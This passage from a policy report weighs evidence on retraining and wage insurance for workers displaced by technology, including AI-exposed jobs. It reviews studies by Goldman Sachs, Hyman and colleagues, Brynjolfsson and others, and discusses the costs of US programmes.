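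Card and colleagues found that randomized trials and other designs gave similar results on average, once they adjusted for differences in programmes and participants. This is mildly reassuring about selection bias, but they included only studies that had a proper comparison group or corrected for who enrolled, and Goldman's comparison may not meet that standard.

### Agreement and disagreement with Goldman

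Most of these studies support Goldman's claim that training helps displaced workers stay in work. The average effect after two years is 6.7 points, and Hyman's extra 0.64 quarters a year equals 16% of the year. Neither figure is directly comparable with Goldman's 10 points, which most likely refer to the chance of any new spell of unemployment rather than time in work.

Much of the gap between Goldman's pay result and the larger Washington estimates could come from what each measures. By the Washington estimates, a man who completes a third of a year of technical courses would earn a little under 5% more, and a third of that gain, about 1.6%, would come from a higher hourly wage. For a woman, the wage gain would be about 3%. If Mei and Rindels measured wages rather than earnings, their 2-point result is about what a short technical course should produce.

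The two studies differ more on how long the benefit lasts. Hyman's trainees had no advantage left by the tenth year, while Goldman's retrained workers still had about 2 percentage points more wage growth over the decade. The difference would be easier to explain if Goldman's workers took longer courses, because the gains in Hyman's study lasted where training was longer. A ten-year growth figure can also miss earlier gains like those Hyman found. A worker who earned $50,000 more during the decade but ended on the same pay as everyone else would show no extra growth.

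The Austrian evidence on job stability is the hardest to reconcile with Goldman's findings. Training there shortened the current spell of unemployment but either slightly reduced the security of the next job or left it unchanged. However, Schmidpeter and Winter-Ebmer followed people only to the end of that first job and did not distinguish those who were laid off from those who left for something better. A worker who took a stopgap job after a course and moved to a better one six months later would therefore count against training in the Austrian figures but in its favour in Goldman's.

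## Evidence from workers in AI-exposed jobs

The April study followed workers displaced by technologies that predate today's AI. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so nobody will have ten years of data on workers it displaced until late 2032 at the earliest. For now, researchers can follow people for only a short time after they leave AI-exposed jobs, which are jobs where current AI can do or speed up a large share of the tasks.

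### What exposure measures

Researchers work out an occupation's exposure to AI from a list of its tasks, not from what has happened to its workers. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) describes one widely used scale, in which human raters and ChatGPT judge whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes. A task counts fully if the model could do this alone, and half if it would need extra software. An occupation with ten tasks scores 0.5 if four count fully and two count half.

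Among people in US training programmes, the most common highly exposed jobs were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk, as Karen Ni, one of the four researchers, told the Harvard Gazette (2025). The least exposed were mostly manual workers, such as movers and packagers.

Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, point out that exposure to AI means a job's tasks may change, and that only some of those changes will lead to job losses. A customer service agent who can answer a query in half the time may lose her job, or she may keep it and handle twice as many queries. According to *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, exposure often goes with higher wages, because AI makes many exposed workers more productive.

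People also lose exposed jobs for reasons unrelated to AI, as when a clerk's employer moves to another state. In the government's survey of displaced workers, people can report that their workplace closed or moved, that there was too little work, or that their employer abolished their position, but none of these answers shows whether AI was the cause.

Employers rarely attribute layoffs to AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that Goldman economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Most of them probably came in 2026, since the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 120,000 in the first nine months of that year. That leaves roughly 90,000 by the end of 2025, or about 1% of the 7.4 million Americans displaced from 2023 through 2025. The two counts may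 differ somewhat, and companies can hide or exaggerate AI's role. Even so, most people laid off from exposed jobs in those years probably lost them for other reasons.

### Goldman's follow-up

Pierfrancesco Mei published a follow-up to the April study on 29 October 2026. He analysed more than 15,000 workers who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025, using the government survey that asks people every two years about jobs they lost in the previous three years. Lichtenberg reports that people displaced from AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, and were about 10 percentage points more likely to still be unemployed a year after losing their jobs. Mei called these effects "comparable in magnitude" to those of earlier technologies.

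The extra month closely matches the April result. The one-year figure is harder to interpret because the latest government survey was in January 2026. Of the people who lost jobs in 2025, only those laid off at the very start of the year could have been out of work for twelve months by then. Mei must have relied on a small group, projected the result from how fast people were finding work, or used "a year" loosely.

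The number of workers is also modest, at 15,000 over ten years, or about 1,500 a year. If a third of those displaced in 2025 came from exposed jobs, that group would have 500 workers. If 30% of them were unemployed, compared with 20% of the others, the margin of error on the 10-point gap would be about 5 points. The difference would probably be real, but it could be anywhere from 5 to 15 points.

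It is less certain that AI caused the difference. If laid-off clerks and programmers already took a month longer than other people to find work in 2017, AI can't be the reason. Mei's data go back far enough to check this.

In the follow-up, workers aged 35 and over who lost AI-exposed jobs took about five weeks longer than other displaced workers to find a full-time job, and those under 35 took about three weeks longer. The younger workers also held fewer temporary jobs before finding full-time work and were less likely to need a second job alongside the new one. This agrees with the April finding that younger workers recover better, but the difference in search times is only two weeks. If individual search times have a standard deviation of 15 weeks, and half of the workers in the example above were under 35, the margin of error on that difference would be about three weeks. Mei considers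 it too early to judge how the effects vary by education or place.

Lichtenberg also writes that the jobs older workers find after the longer search are AI-exposed too. People tend to return to work they know, so this is what would happen without retraining. As with earlier technologies, taking another exposed job could leave them at risk from the next wave of automation, although AI will help workers in some exposed jobs.

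The follow-up compares people who lost exposed jobs with other displaced workers, so it doesn't test whether retraining helps. It is also too soon to test that, because under the April study's definition someone who lost a job in 2025 has until 2028 to enrol, and the ten-year results would arrive in 2035.

### Official figures on re-employment and pay

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' summary of the survey, *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026), shows little sign that exposed workers had unusual trouble getting back to work. It covers the 3.3 million people who lost jobs they had held for at least three years, 746,000 more than in the previous survey. About 66% of them had work again by January 2026, the same share as two years earlier. Another 18% were unemployed and 16% had left the labour force.

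| Lost job | Share with work in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sales and office | 69.2% |
| Natural resources, construction and maintenance | 67.4% |
| Management and professional | 65.3% |
| Production, transport and moving goods | 65.3% |
| Service | 65.2% |

Sales and office work includes many of the most exposed occupations, yet its workers did at least as well as anyone else. These figures aren't strong evidence against Goldman's result, because the groups are broad and include people who lost jobs in 2023. Few firms made much use of AI then, and those people have had up to three years to find new work. The share unemployed among people displaced from professional and related jobs rose to 20.4%, which fits Goldman's result.

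Pay got clearly worse. The share of re-employed full-time workers earning at least as much as in their old jobs fell from 62% to 49%. But these figures cover displaced workers of every kind, and the drop may mostly be a return to normal, because people who lost jobs in 2021 and 2022 were looking for work during a severe labour shortage, when many employers were raising pay to attract staff.

Unemployment insurance claims provide more recent evidence. California Policy Lab's *Tracking AI Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (2026) shows no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations up to May 2026, although claims by college-educated workers in those occupations rose. Benjamin Hyman, one of the researchers, also sees signs of trouble in the San Francisco Bay Area and in industries with many technology jobs, according to California Policy Lab's *California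 Launches First-in-the-Nation Tool Linking AI Exposure to Unemployment Insurance Trends*.

In the April study, college-educated workers lost about half as much as others. If AI displaces more of them than earlier technologies did, average losses could be smaller. But losses could be larger if a degree protected people mainly by getting them into analytical jobs that AI can now partly do.

### Retraining for people from exposed jobs

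*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, by Hyman, Benjamin Lahey, Karen Ni and Laura Pilossoph, comes closest to testing retraining for exposed workers. In an earlier study of Trade Adjustment Assistance, Hyman found large gains from training that faded within ten years. The new study uses records from the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act and its predecessor, laws that have funded courses for displaced workers and people on low incomes.

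The records cover more than 1.6 million periods of training from 2012 to 2023. Only 22% include complete occupation codes, and further exclusions left about 108,000. The researchers matched each trainee with someone who had received only job-search help, had left their programme in the same year, and came from the same broad occupation group with a similar level of exposure. They also looked for the closest match on age, sex, schooling, location and other characteristics.

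The researchers then compared earnings in the three quarters after each programme. The amounts below are in 2010 dollars. The figure for less exposed occupations is calculated from their statement that exposed workers gained about 25% less.

| Trainees | Extra earnings per quarter over matched job seekers |
|---|---|
| From less exposed occupations | About $1,960 |
| From exposed occupations | About $1,470 |
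| Aiming for an exposed occupation | About $1,040 |

For people from exposed occupations, the gain from retraining was about $1,470 a quarter, or about 14% of earnings. Trainees stayed in their programmes one or two quarters longer than the people they were matched with. Their old pay was about $11,000 a quarter, so a trainee who earned nothing in that extra time would need two to four years of the higher earnings to make up the loss. Nobody knows whether the gain lasts that long, because the records stop after nine months.

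Hyman and colleagues' comparison has some protection against selection bias. Caseworkers decide who can take a course, so enrolling isn't entirely the worker's choice. Trainees and their matches also had similar earnings before the programme, even though the researchers hadn't matched them on earnings. LaLonde's data failed this placebo test. But caseworkers may give places to people they expect to succeed, and matched people could still differ in ambition or in job offers missing from the records.

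The national trial at US job centres found that offering training had no clear effect on earnings. This neither confirms nor contradicts the matched estimate of a 14% gain, because the trial could hardly have detected a gain of that size. The offer raised the share of people who trained by only 9 percentage points, so a gain of $1,470 a quarter for each extra trainee would have raised average earnings among everyone offered training by about $130. By the third year, people with the offer were earning $149 a quarter more than those without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

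The main analysis includes only people with earnings in all three quarters before and after the programme, so it measures how much people earned once they had work, not whether training protected them from another spell of unemployment. It is therefore more relevant to Goldman's 2-point result on wage growth than to its 10-point result on unemployment.

### Aiming for exposed or less exposed work

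Exposed workers who trained for any occupation gained an average of $1,470. Those who aimed for exposed occupations gained $1,040, or 29% less. Because the average includes this group, those who aimed for other occupations must have gained more than $1,470. If each group made up half of the trainees, the second group must have gained about $1,900.

An "exposed" target is an occupation whose tasks AI could do, such as office clerk. Training for one may involve no AI at all, so the lower return doesn't mean that learning to use AI lowers a worker's pay. A nurse who learns to use an AI system for medical notes gains an AI skill without choosing an exposed occupation. The lower return may only mean that clerical courses do little to raise earnings, as Jacobson and colleagues found for non-technical courses in Washington State in the 1990s.

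Hyman and colleagues call an occupation "AI-retrainable" if people leaving it tend to move into more AI-exposed work and earn more than their matches. Between 25% and 40% of occupations qualified. Legal workers, most of them paralegals, ranked highest. Moving into exposed work could therefore lead to higher earnings at the time, but the new jobs weren't necessarily secure, since better AI could later reduce demand for them.

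In a revised version that added data for 2024, Hyman and colleagues reported that the gain for people from exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. The gain for people from less exposed occupations was high throughout. The researchers attribute the rise mainly to trainees moving into less exposed occupations, and partly to more courses that teach skills AI complements.

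AI and staff shortages may both have made retraining more valuable. The timing suggests a role for AI. In the earlier version, the researchers thought the gains were largest in recent years because employers were short of staff and more willing to consider people they would normally have turned down. A certificate helps an applicant more when employers are willing to consider them. But staff shortages alone don't easily explain why the gain rose so much for one group of trainees and not the other.

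*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* uses records from the same federal programme but rejects AI exposure as a measure, partly because exposed jobs are mostly well paid and the programme rarely places people in them, and partly because AI had little or no effect on jobs before 2023. Hyman and colleagues, by contrast, found more trainees from the most exposed fifth of occupations than from any other fifth.

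Much of this disagreement is about how to define exposure. For their main results, Hyman and colleagues used a scale from before ChatGPT, which rates routine mental work, such as a cashier's or a clerk's, as highly exposed. Newer scales based on language models also give high ratings to better-paid analytical work. Most of the "AI-exposed" trainees were therefore much like Goldman's technology-displaced workers. The results support the claim that retraining can raise pay for people leaving routine office work, but they are weaker evidence about a lawyer or programmer displaced by AI in 2027.

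### Young people without a first job

AI's clearest effect on employment so far may be on people who do not yet have a job. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers, to follow 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. The researchers found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

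The shortfall came from less hiring, not more layoffs. Young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and the drop was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure.

Several findings give good reason to doubt that AI caused the whole gap. The difference in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations fell from 18 percentage points to 9 when the researchers allowed for the share of workers with degrees. In a second sample of firms, it fell from 19 points to 6, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. A weak market for graduates might therefore explain much of the gap. Alternatively, education may be part of how AI affects employment, because language models are good at the kind of written knowledge that colleges teach. Exposed and less exposed jobs had also begun to diverge before ChatGPT,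 particularly during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records.

One important feature of the declines does fit an AI explanation. They were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while young people's employment held up in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have also found weaker hiring of young people into exposed jobs in the United States and Britain.

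Retraining programmes for displaced workers generally require a lost job, so they don't help graduates who have never been hired. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people can learn from books, while the practical knowledge of experienced workers is harder to replace. Recent graduates have plenty of book knowledge but lack practical knowledge, so a long internship like Year Up's may suit them better than more time in class.

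The hiring result also matters for older workers who retrain. A 45-year-old bookkeeper who completes a programming course becomes a beginner and has to apply for the junior jobs that firms are filling less often. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted workers by age, not by years in the occupation, so they can't show whether employers treat older beginners like young ones. If employers do, the finding that experienced workers are safe won't apply to people who have just changed occupations.

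### Whether earlier technologies are a guide

In the April study, retrained workers seemed to gain security by moving into analytical jobs that computers made more valuable. AI may weaken that protection because it can do some analytical work itself. Hyman and colleagues found that the older measure of exposure rises with routine mental work, while the language-model measure rises with non-routine mental work as well. Programming was a sensible choice for a displaced clerk in 1995, but software development is now one of the most exposed occupations.

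AI also improves a lot in the time it takes to complete a course. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite software engineering tests on which AI's score rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. Someone who started a two-year programming course in 2023 would have graduated into a very different job market from the one they had planned for. Hyman's trade study suggests this was already a problem with slower technologies, since gains from short courses disappeared as the skills became obsolete.

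Firms don't replace workers as soon as AI can do their tasks. Neil Thompson, an economist at MIT, said on a Goldman Sachs podcast in June 2026 that a firm must first give the system the right information, which may be private or scattered across many records, and that the system has to cost less than the worker. He expects large firms to automate well before small ones, and many tasks to remain unautomated for a long time. Lichtenberg reports Census Bureau figures showing that only 25% of US business establishments were using AI by late 2026. If AI spreads slowly, workers would have time to see which jobs are shrinking and to finish retraining before they lose their own.

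Joseph Briggs said on the same podcast that about 85% of US job growth over the past 80 years came from positions that technology had created. He expects AI to displace about 15 million workers over ten years, or 1.5 million a year. The economy creates about 30 million jobs a year and loses 29 million, so a 5% rise in job creation would absorb the displaced workers. Daron Acemoglu, also of MIT, is less confident because he sees no economic law that guarantees enough new jobs. He expects larger losses over 10 to 15 years if companies keep investing in AI that replaces workers instead of AI that helps them.

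Even if there are enough jobs overall, displaced workers may not be able to do them. Data centre construction has been one of the clearest sources of new work so far. Dong and Briggs estimate that, since 2022, construction employment linked to data centres has grown by 319,000 more than the general trend in construction. This exceeds the 208,000 layoffs that companies attribute to AI, but few laid-off marketing assistants can quickly become electricians, and the work ends when the buildings are finished.

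Retraining could still protect people, but perhaps by moving them into different jobs from those in the April study. The revised study by Hyman and colleagues points towards work that AI is less able to do, whether or not it is more analytical. Some of those jobs, in health care for example, require a great deal of judgement, while others are manual. It is harder to say whether the benefit would be as large as Goldman found, because that depends on how secure the new jobs prove to be, and workers now have less history to go on when they choose one.

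### How many workers may need to move

Goldman has raised its displacement forecast. In August 2025, Briggs and Dong estimated that AI could displace 6% to 7% of US workers, within a range of 3% to 14%. The bank was still using that estimate in April 2026, but by June Briggs had raised it to about 9%. Lichtenberg notes that Goldman assumed AI would eventually raise productivity by 15% in both estimates, so the increase doesn't reflect higher expectations for productivity. Briggs based the newer figure on the past relationship between productivity gains and displacement, so it already depends on AI resembling earlier technologies.

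Spread over ten years, 15 million displaced workers would be 1.5 million a year, or about 60% of the current rate, which averaged 2.5 million a year from 2023 through 2025. Not all of them would be laid off, since Briggs first described them as workers who would be "reallocated to new positions". Some could change jobs without becoming unemployed.

McKinsey researchers reached a similar total. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, estimate that about 11 million workers, or 7% of employees, may need to change occupation by 2035. Their range is 6 to 16 million, depending largely on how fast firms automate. They also looked at how hard the moves would be:

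- About one in seven of these workers could move into a growing occupation with little or no retraining and no loss of pay.
- Almost half would face large gaps in skills, lower pay or a need for further credentials.
- The rest would need to learn a moderate amount or accept some loss of pay.

On those figures, roughly 1.6 million people could move easily and about 5 million would find it very difficult. About 85% of growing jobs require a credential, so even a worker with suitable skills may need to take a course to earn one. These results come from a model and depend on guesses about which jobs will grow. But they suggest that the short vocational courses that may have counted as retraining in the April study would not be enough for many people.

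Manning and Aguirre are more optimistic about exposed workers as a whole. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, a version of their study that covers 300 occupations, found that 23.9 million of the 34.7 million most exposed workers were in occupations whose workers have an above-average ability to cope with a job change. The two studies are compatible because McKinsey counted only people in declining occupations, who are mostly low-paid, whereas many exposed workers are well paid and may never need to move. Manning and Aguirre estimate that 3.3 million workers, or 6.1 million in another version, are both highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt. Most of these workers do clerical and administrative work, as did many of the workers whom earlier technologies displaced.

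### If the layoffs wait for a recession

Few of these moves have happened yet. Employers announced a record 38,579 job cuts because of AI in May 2026, but only 1,265 in October. New claims for unemployment benefits were near record lows in the autumn. Goldman expects both hiring and layoffs to stay low through 2027, with AI displacing more people in later years (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*).

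Luck may partly explain why AI caused little unemployment at first. Goldman economists Peng and Walker found that secretaries, information clerks and sales representatives were in especially short supply when ChatGPT was released, according to Fortune (2026). When AI reduced openings in those occupations, it mostly eased the shortage instead of putting people out of work. Once the shortage is gone, it can't absorb further reductions.

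Briggs thinks a recession would make the layoffs happen sooner. The share of Americans in routine jobs fell sharply in the downturns of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and never returned to its earlier level. In the 25 occupations that past technologies hit hardest, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. Goldman doesn't forecast a recession for 2027, although US employment fell by 6,000 in November 2026, when forecasters had expected it to rise by 90,000.

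A recession would also affect how much retraining helps, but the evidence on this conflicts. Hyman and colleagues found that federal training helped most when employers were short of staff, which suggests that people laid off in a slump would gain less. But Hyman's trade study found larger gains in counties with high unemployment, and Card and colleagues found that programmes worked best for people who enrolled in a downturn and finished in a recovery. These results are consistent if the job market at the end of the course matters most. The federal study matched people by the year they left their programmes, and the years with the largest gains were good years to look for work. A worker who lost their job early in a recession might then do well from a two-year course, while a three-month course could end when few employers were hiring.

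## What the finding suggests for policy

Mei and Rindels concluded that retraining programmes "could help to mitigate" some of the harm from AI displacement, as quoted by Sor. A government deciding whether to pay for such programmes would need to know which courses to fund, for which workers and at what cost. Mei and Rindels's results don't answer these questions, because the researchers grouped all vocational and technical courses together, regardless of who paid for them.

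Some public money for retraining subsidises people who would have trained anyway. In the national trial at US job centres, 54% of displaced workers trained when they could get money for a course, compared with 43% when they could not. If all 54 trainees in every 100 workers eligible for funding used the average $3,500 voucher, the government would spend $189,000 to get 11 more people into training, or about $17,000 for each.

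### A break-even example

Suppose a displaced worker could earn $60,000 a year in the next job. On Goldman's figures, retraining would be worth about $8,900 over ten years:

- $6,600 comes from the extra 2 percentage points of wage growth, if the gap in pay opens evenly over the decade.
- $2,300 comes from less unemployment, if one trainee in ten avoids a 20-week spell that would have cost $23,000 in pay.

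At $60,000 a year, a week's pay is about $1,150. An eight-week delay in returning to work would therefore cancel the whole benefit, even without counting tuition.

This calculation assumes that training caused the entire difference Goldman found, although selection probably explains part of it. It counts no benefit after the tenth year, treats a dollar in year ten as worth the same as a dollar today, and leaves out taxes and unemployment benefits. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

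| Assumption | Benefit | Delay that cancels it | Same, after a $3,500 course |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $8,900 | 8 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Training caused only half the difference | $4,450 | 4 weeks | 1 week |
| The whole pay gap opens at once | $14,300 | 12 weeks | 9 weeks |
| The pay gain lasts 20 years | $20,900 | 18 weeks | 15 weeks |

Retraining can delay a return to work by much less than the length of the course. Someone who would have spent 12 weeks looking for work anyway loses only four weeks' pay by taking a 16-week course, if a job is waiting at the end of it. Someone who studies in the evening while employed may lose no pay.

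Longer courses must raise earnings more to repay their cost. A year of training under Trade Adjustment Assistance typically cost $7,500, and a worker who could have had a job all year would also give up $60,000 in pay. The Washington State estimates show that a year of technical courses raised men's earnings by 14%, or $8,400 on this salary, which would repay the $67,500 in eight years. Women's earnings rose by 29%, which would repay it in about four. At the average gain for all courses, repayment would take more than twelve years for men and nearly nine for women. The choice of subject therefore affects the repayment time far more than the price of the course does.

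The result is slightly different for the government's budget. Suppose the government collects 25 cents in tax on each extra dollar of pay and spends $400 a week on each person who draws unemployment benefits. It would then collect about $2,200 in tax on the $8,900 and save another $800 from lower unemployment, which together nearly cover a $3,500 voucher. But an eight-week delay would cost it $2,300 in tax and up to $3,200 in benefits. A cheap course can therefore easily cost the public more than an expensive one if it keeps people out of work longer.

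### When to start

Goldman counts anyone who enrolled within three years as retrained, so its result can't show whether it is better to enrol early or late. Enrolling at once wastes time for people who would have found a good job within weeks. But in Austria, long waits for courses greatly reduced the benefit of training.

A sensible compromise would be to offer courses early to people who are unlikely to get their old kind of work back, which their occupation predicts fairly well on the day of the layoff. US states already estimate which benefit claimants are likely to use up their benefits and send those people to job-search help. States could use a similar estimate to offer a laid-off typist a course in the first month and to give a laid-off nurse help with applications first. Some of these predictions would be wrong, so workers should be able to decline the course without losing their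 benefits.

Trainees also give up less pay when jobs are scarce, which is an argument for funding more training places in a recession. Under a fixed yearly budget, the same money has to cover more people when unemployment rises. Congress could avoid this with a formula that automatically raises training funds as unemployment rises.

### Income during the course

Most states pay unemployment benefits for no more than 26 weeks, so a worker on a one-year course needs another source of income for at least half of it. If a government covers only tuition, the people who enrol will tend to be those with savings or a working spouse. Jacobs (2025) points out in *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining* that families with no savings may find a course too risky even when the government pays them to attend.

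Extending benefits helps with this problem but can lengthen the delay, especially if only full-time trainees qualify, as was mostly the case under Trade Adjustment Assistance. A better rule might also pay part-time students and let trainees who find a suitable job early keep some of the remaining money. That would reward finishing quickly, though it could tempt people to drop a useful course for a job that doesn't last.

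Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* questions whether unemployment insurance, which provides temporary, partial payments, could support millions of workers if AI caused widespread job losses. A clerk laid off because her employer had a bad quarter may need only a few months of support before going back to similar work. If her occupation is shrinking, the payments may end before she has worked out what else to do.

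### Choosing the occupation

Governments have tried to retrain workers for automation since at least 1962, when Congress passed the Manpower Development and Training Act. According to Jacobs, 1.9 million people took part between 1963 and 1972. Men typically trained as machine-shop workers, car mechanics and welders, and women for clerical and administrative jobs. Computers later eliminated much of that clerical work. Even so, a woman who learned to type in 1965 may have had twenty years of steady employment from it, enough for most people to consider the training successful.

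Jacobs reports that workers very often retrain from one job that is easy to automate into another, and that the people who run programmes find it hard to predict which skills employers will want. Bank tellers are a good example of this difficulty. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of Generative AI on Labor Markets* (2026) describes how banks installed cash machines in the 1970s and 1980s, yet employed more tellers overall because they opened more branches. Teller numbers fell only later, as banking moved online. An adviser who correctly predicted the spread of cash machines in 1980, and therefore warned people away from the job, would have been wrong about employment for years.

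More education used to be a fairly safe answer, because earlier technologies mostly replaced people with little or moderate schooling. According to the same briefing, generative AI learns from examples of people's work and can do some tasks that used to require years of study, so it is no longer clear which qualifications are safe.

A government can avoid the worst choices without predicting the job market ten years ahead. It can refuse to fund courses for occupations that are already shrinking. The federal training records give some support for this, since trainees who aimed for AI-exposed occupations gained roughly half as much as those who aimed for others. The government can also publish what past students of each course later earned, next to what similar people earned without it. Many of the women in the Washington State study chose subjects that did little for their pay. Some had good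 reasons, but others may not have known how much the gain in pay differed between subjects.

Local habit seems to influence the choice as well. Jacobs reports that just under half of participants in US training programmes take classroom courses, but the share ranges from 14% in one state to 96% in another. Workers' needs can hardly vary that much, so much of the difference probably comes from which providers are nearby.

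### Employers

Sectoral programmes have had the best results in trials. Jacobs accepts that the evidence on them is "overwhelmingly positive" but doubts that the results would carry over to programmes elsewhere. He also argues that sectoral training may change who gets the good jobs without creating more of them.

The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that focuses on workers' pay and bargaining power, gives an example of this from the mid-2010s, when many employers used software that rejected anyone out of work for more than six months. Some people proposed banning the practice. The institute argues that a ban would have helped some of the long-term unemployed only at the expense of other unemployed applicants, because there were too few jobs for all of them.

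In a slump, a training certificate could help one worker beat another to the only vacancy without reducing unemployment. A trial would count the whole gain as a success, since the person who lost out is usually not in the study. But when firms can't fill their vacancies, a new technician takes a job that would otherwise have stayed empty. This is a reason to ask employers for evidence of vacancies before paying for a course, and perhaps for a promise to interview everyone who finishes.

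Employers may also use subsidies for training they would have provided anyway. Some of the retrained workers in the Goldman study may have received this kind of training. Public money could do more for people no employer has yet agreed to hire.

Some governments hold back part of a training provider's fee until its graduates have been in work for a while. This encourages providers to help trainees find jobs, but also to turn away applicants who look hard to place. Paying providers more for graduates who had been unemployed for a long time before training would reduce the incentive to reject them.

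### Wage insurance for older workers

Lichtenberg concludes that older, less mobile workers with skills specific to one occupation have the most to fear. Retraining is also hardest to justify financially for these workers. A man who starts a one-year technical course at 58 and retires at 66 has seven years to recover a cost that would take eight in the example above. Training also tends to raise employment less among older people.

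Trade Adjustment Assistance also let workers aged 50 and over skip the training, take a lower-paid job and receive wage insurance. This insurance paid up to half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, according to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog. Someone whose annual pay fell from $48,000 to $40,000 could receive up to $4,000 a year.

*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) uses the age limit as a natural experiment. People laid off at 49 are much like people laid off at 50, but only the older group qualified immediately. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which leads some people to stop working. The researchers removed that effect by measuring the change at age 50 among workers from plants whose petitions the Labor Department had denied, since those workers couldn't get wage insurance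 at any age.

The data covered 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms. Eligibility for wage insurance raised the share of people in work by 8 to 17 percentage points over the two years after a layoff, but the effect disappeared after four years. Over those four years, eligible workers earned over $18,000 more, not counting the insurance payments, which is a gain of more than a quarter over the $68,630 earned by workers just too young to qualify.

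Most of the gain came from returning to work sooner. Eligible workers spent about 16 fewer weeks out of work over the four years. To gain $18,000 from those weeks alone, they would have had to earn more than $1,100 a week. That seems high, since their slightly younger counterparts averaged $17,000 a year, including time without a job. The direction of the result is therefore more certain than its size.

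The comparison is also partly with training, because workers under 50 could get courses and extended benefits. People in training work less at first, an effect known as lock-in, so some of the early advantage of wage insurance may be that fewer eligible workers were in class. The researchers tested this with a model of job search, and the results suggested that the training option did not explain their findings. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study with data from Virginia, is less favourable to wage insurance. It found that the insurance raised employment at first, but that its long-run effects might be similar to those of training.

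The strongest argument for wage insurance is that it can pay for itself. In the 2024 study, the extra tax revenue and the savings on unemployment benefits exceeded the payments. As a rough calculation, $18,000 in extra earnings taxed at 25% brings in $4,500, and ending the first spell of unemployment 13 weeks sooner saves $5,200 at $400 a week. That is $9,700 per eligible worker before wage insurance payments, and many eligible workers never claim one because their new job pays as much as the old one. The researchers warn that a much larger scheme might do less well, because insured workers could take jobs that other people would have had.

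Wage insurance does little to prevent occupational downgrading, which Mei and Rindels blame for much of the long-term damage. Because the payment grows with the size of the pay cut, it makes downgrading easier to accept. Hyman and colleagues found no sign that eligible workers ended up with lower wages, but those workers were no more likely to change industry, and their first new job lasted no longer. A 52-year-old clerk might go back to clerical work a few months sooner and be just as exposed to further automation. That may be a reasonable tradeoff at her age, but it could be a poor one for a 30-year-old.

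### Wage insurance in Canada and Germany

Two foreign schemes had weaker results, mostly because few people used them. One of them, Canada's Earnings Supplement Project, offered a random sample of displaced workers in five cities 75% of their lost pay for two years, more than the American scheme, but its effects were modest. To qualify, workers had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and many could not. The American scheme had no such deadline, and over 40% of eligible workers who found a job took longer than 26 weeks.

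Germany offered displaced workers aged 50 and over half their lost pay in the first year and 30% in the second, but they had to apply before starting the new job. When researchers sent people information about the scheme, more of them knew about it but hardly any more claimed. The estimated effects on employment varied too widely to be of much use.

A different Canadian programme, the Self-Sufficiency Project, paid half the gap between a person's earnings and a fixed target. It gave people a year to find full-time work. Like the American scheme, it raised employment and paid for itself. The contrast suggests that a government should consider deadlines and paperwork as carefully as the size of the payment. People who have just lost a job are unlikely to plan around a benefit they have barely heard of.

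### What US law offers

The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act is the main source of federal help for displaced workers, and one of its six core programmes is for them. The law's authorization expired in 2020, and Congress then kept the programmes going with yearly spending bills. An attempt to renew the law failed in December 2024, when party leaders dropped the renewal from a spending deal.

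Displaced workers receive little funding. States received about $1.1 billion for them in the 2024 fiscal year, or roughly $440 for each of the 2.5 million people displaced in a typical recent year, and some of that paid for job-search help. If AI displaced 1.5 million people a year and half of them took a $3,500 course, the courses alone would cost $2.6 billion. A year of training and income support on Trade Adjustment Assistance terms would cost about $17 billion for the same number of people.

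Trade Adjustment Assistance, including its wage insurance, has been closed to new groups of workers since July 2022, when the Labor Department's authority to approve their petitions lapsed. The old rules would also have excluded many professionals, because wage insurance covered only new jobs paying up to $50,000.

Workforce Pell is the newest source of help. Pell grants help low-income students pay for college, and a 2025 law extended them to job-training courses of 8 to 15 weeks, starting in July 2026. A state governor must approve each course, at least 70% of students must finish it, and at least 70% of those who finish must find work. Grant size usually depends on income from two years earlier, so someone who has just lost a $60,000 job may get little unless the college adjusts the calculation.

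The 70% employment rule is a weak test of whether a course works because it has no comparison group. Of displaced workers aged 25 to 54 who had held their old job for at least three years, 72.9% had work again by January 2026. That figure includes people who hadn't trained, so a course could pass without teaching its students anything. The law also limits tuition according to what graduates earn, but that rule has no comparison group either. Jacobs makes a similar criticism of the federal workforce programmes, where 70% of participants had jobs both six months and a year after leaving.

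### Whether AI job losses need their own programme

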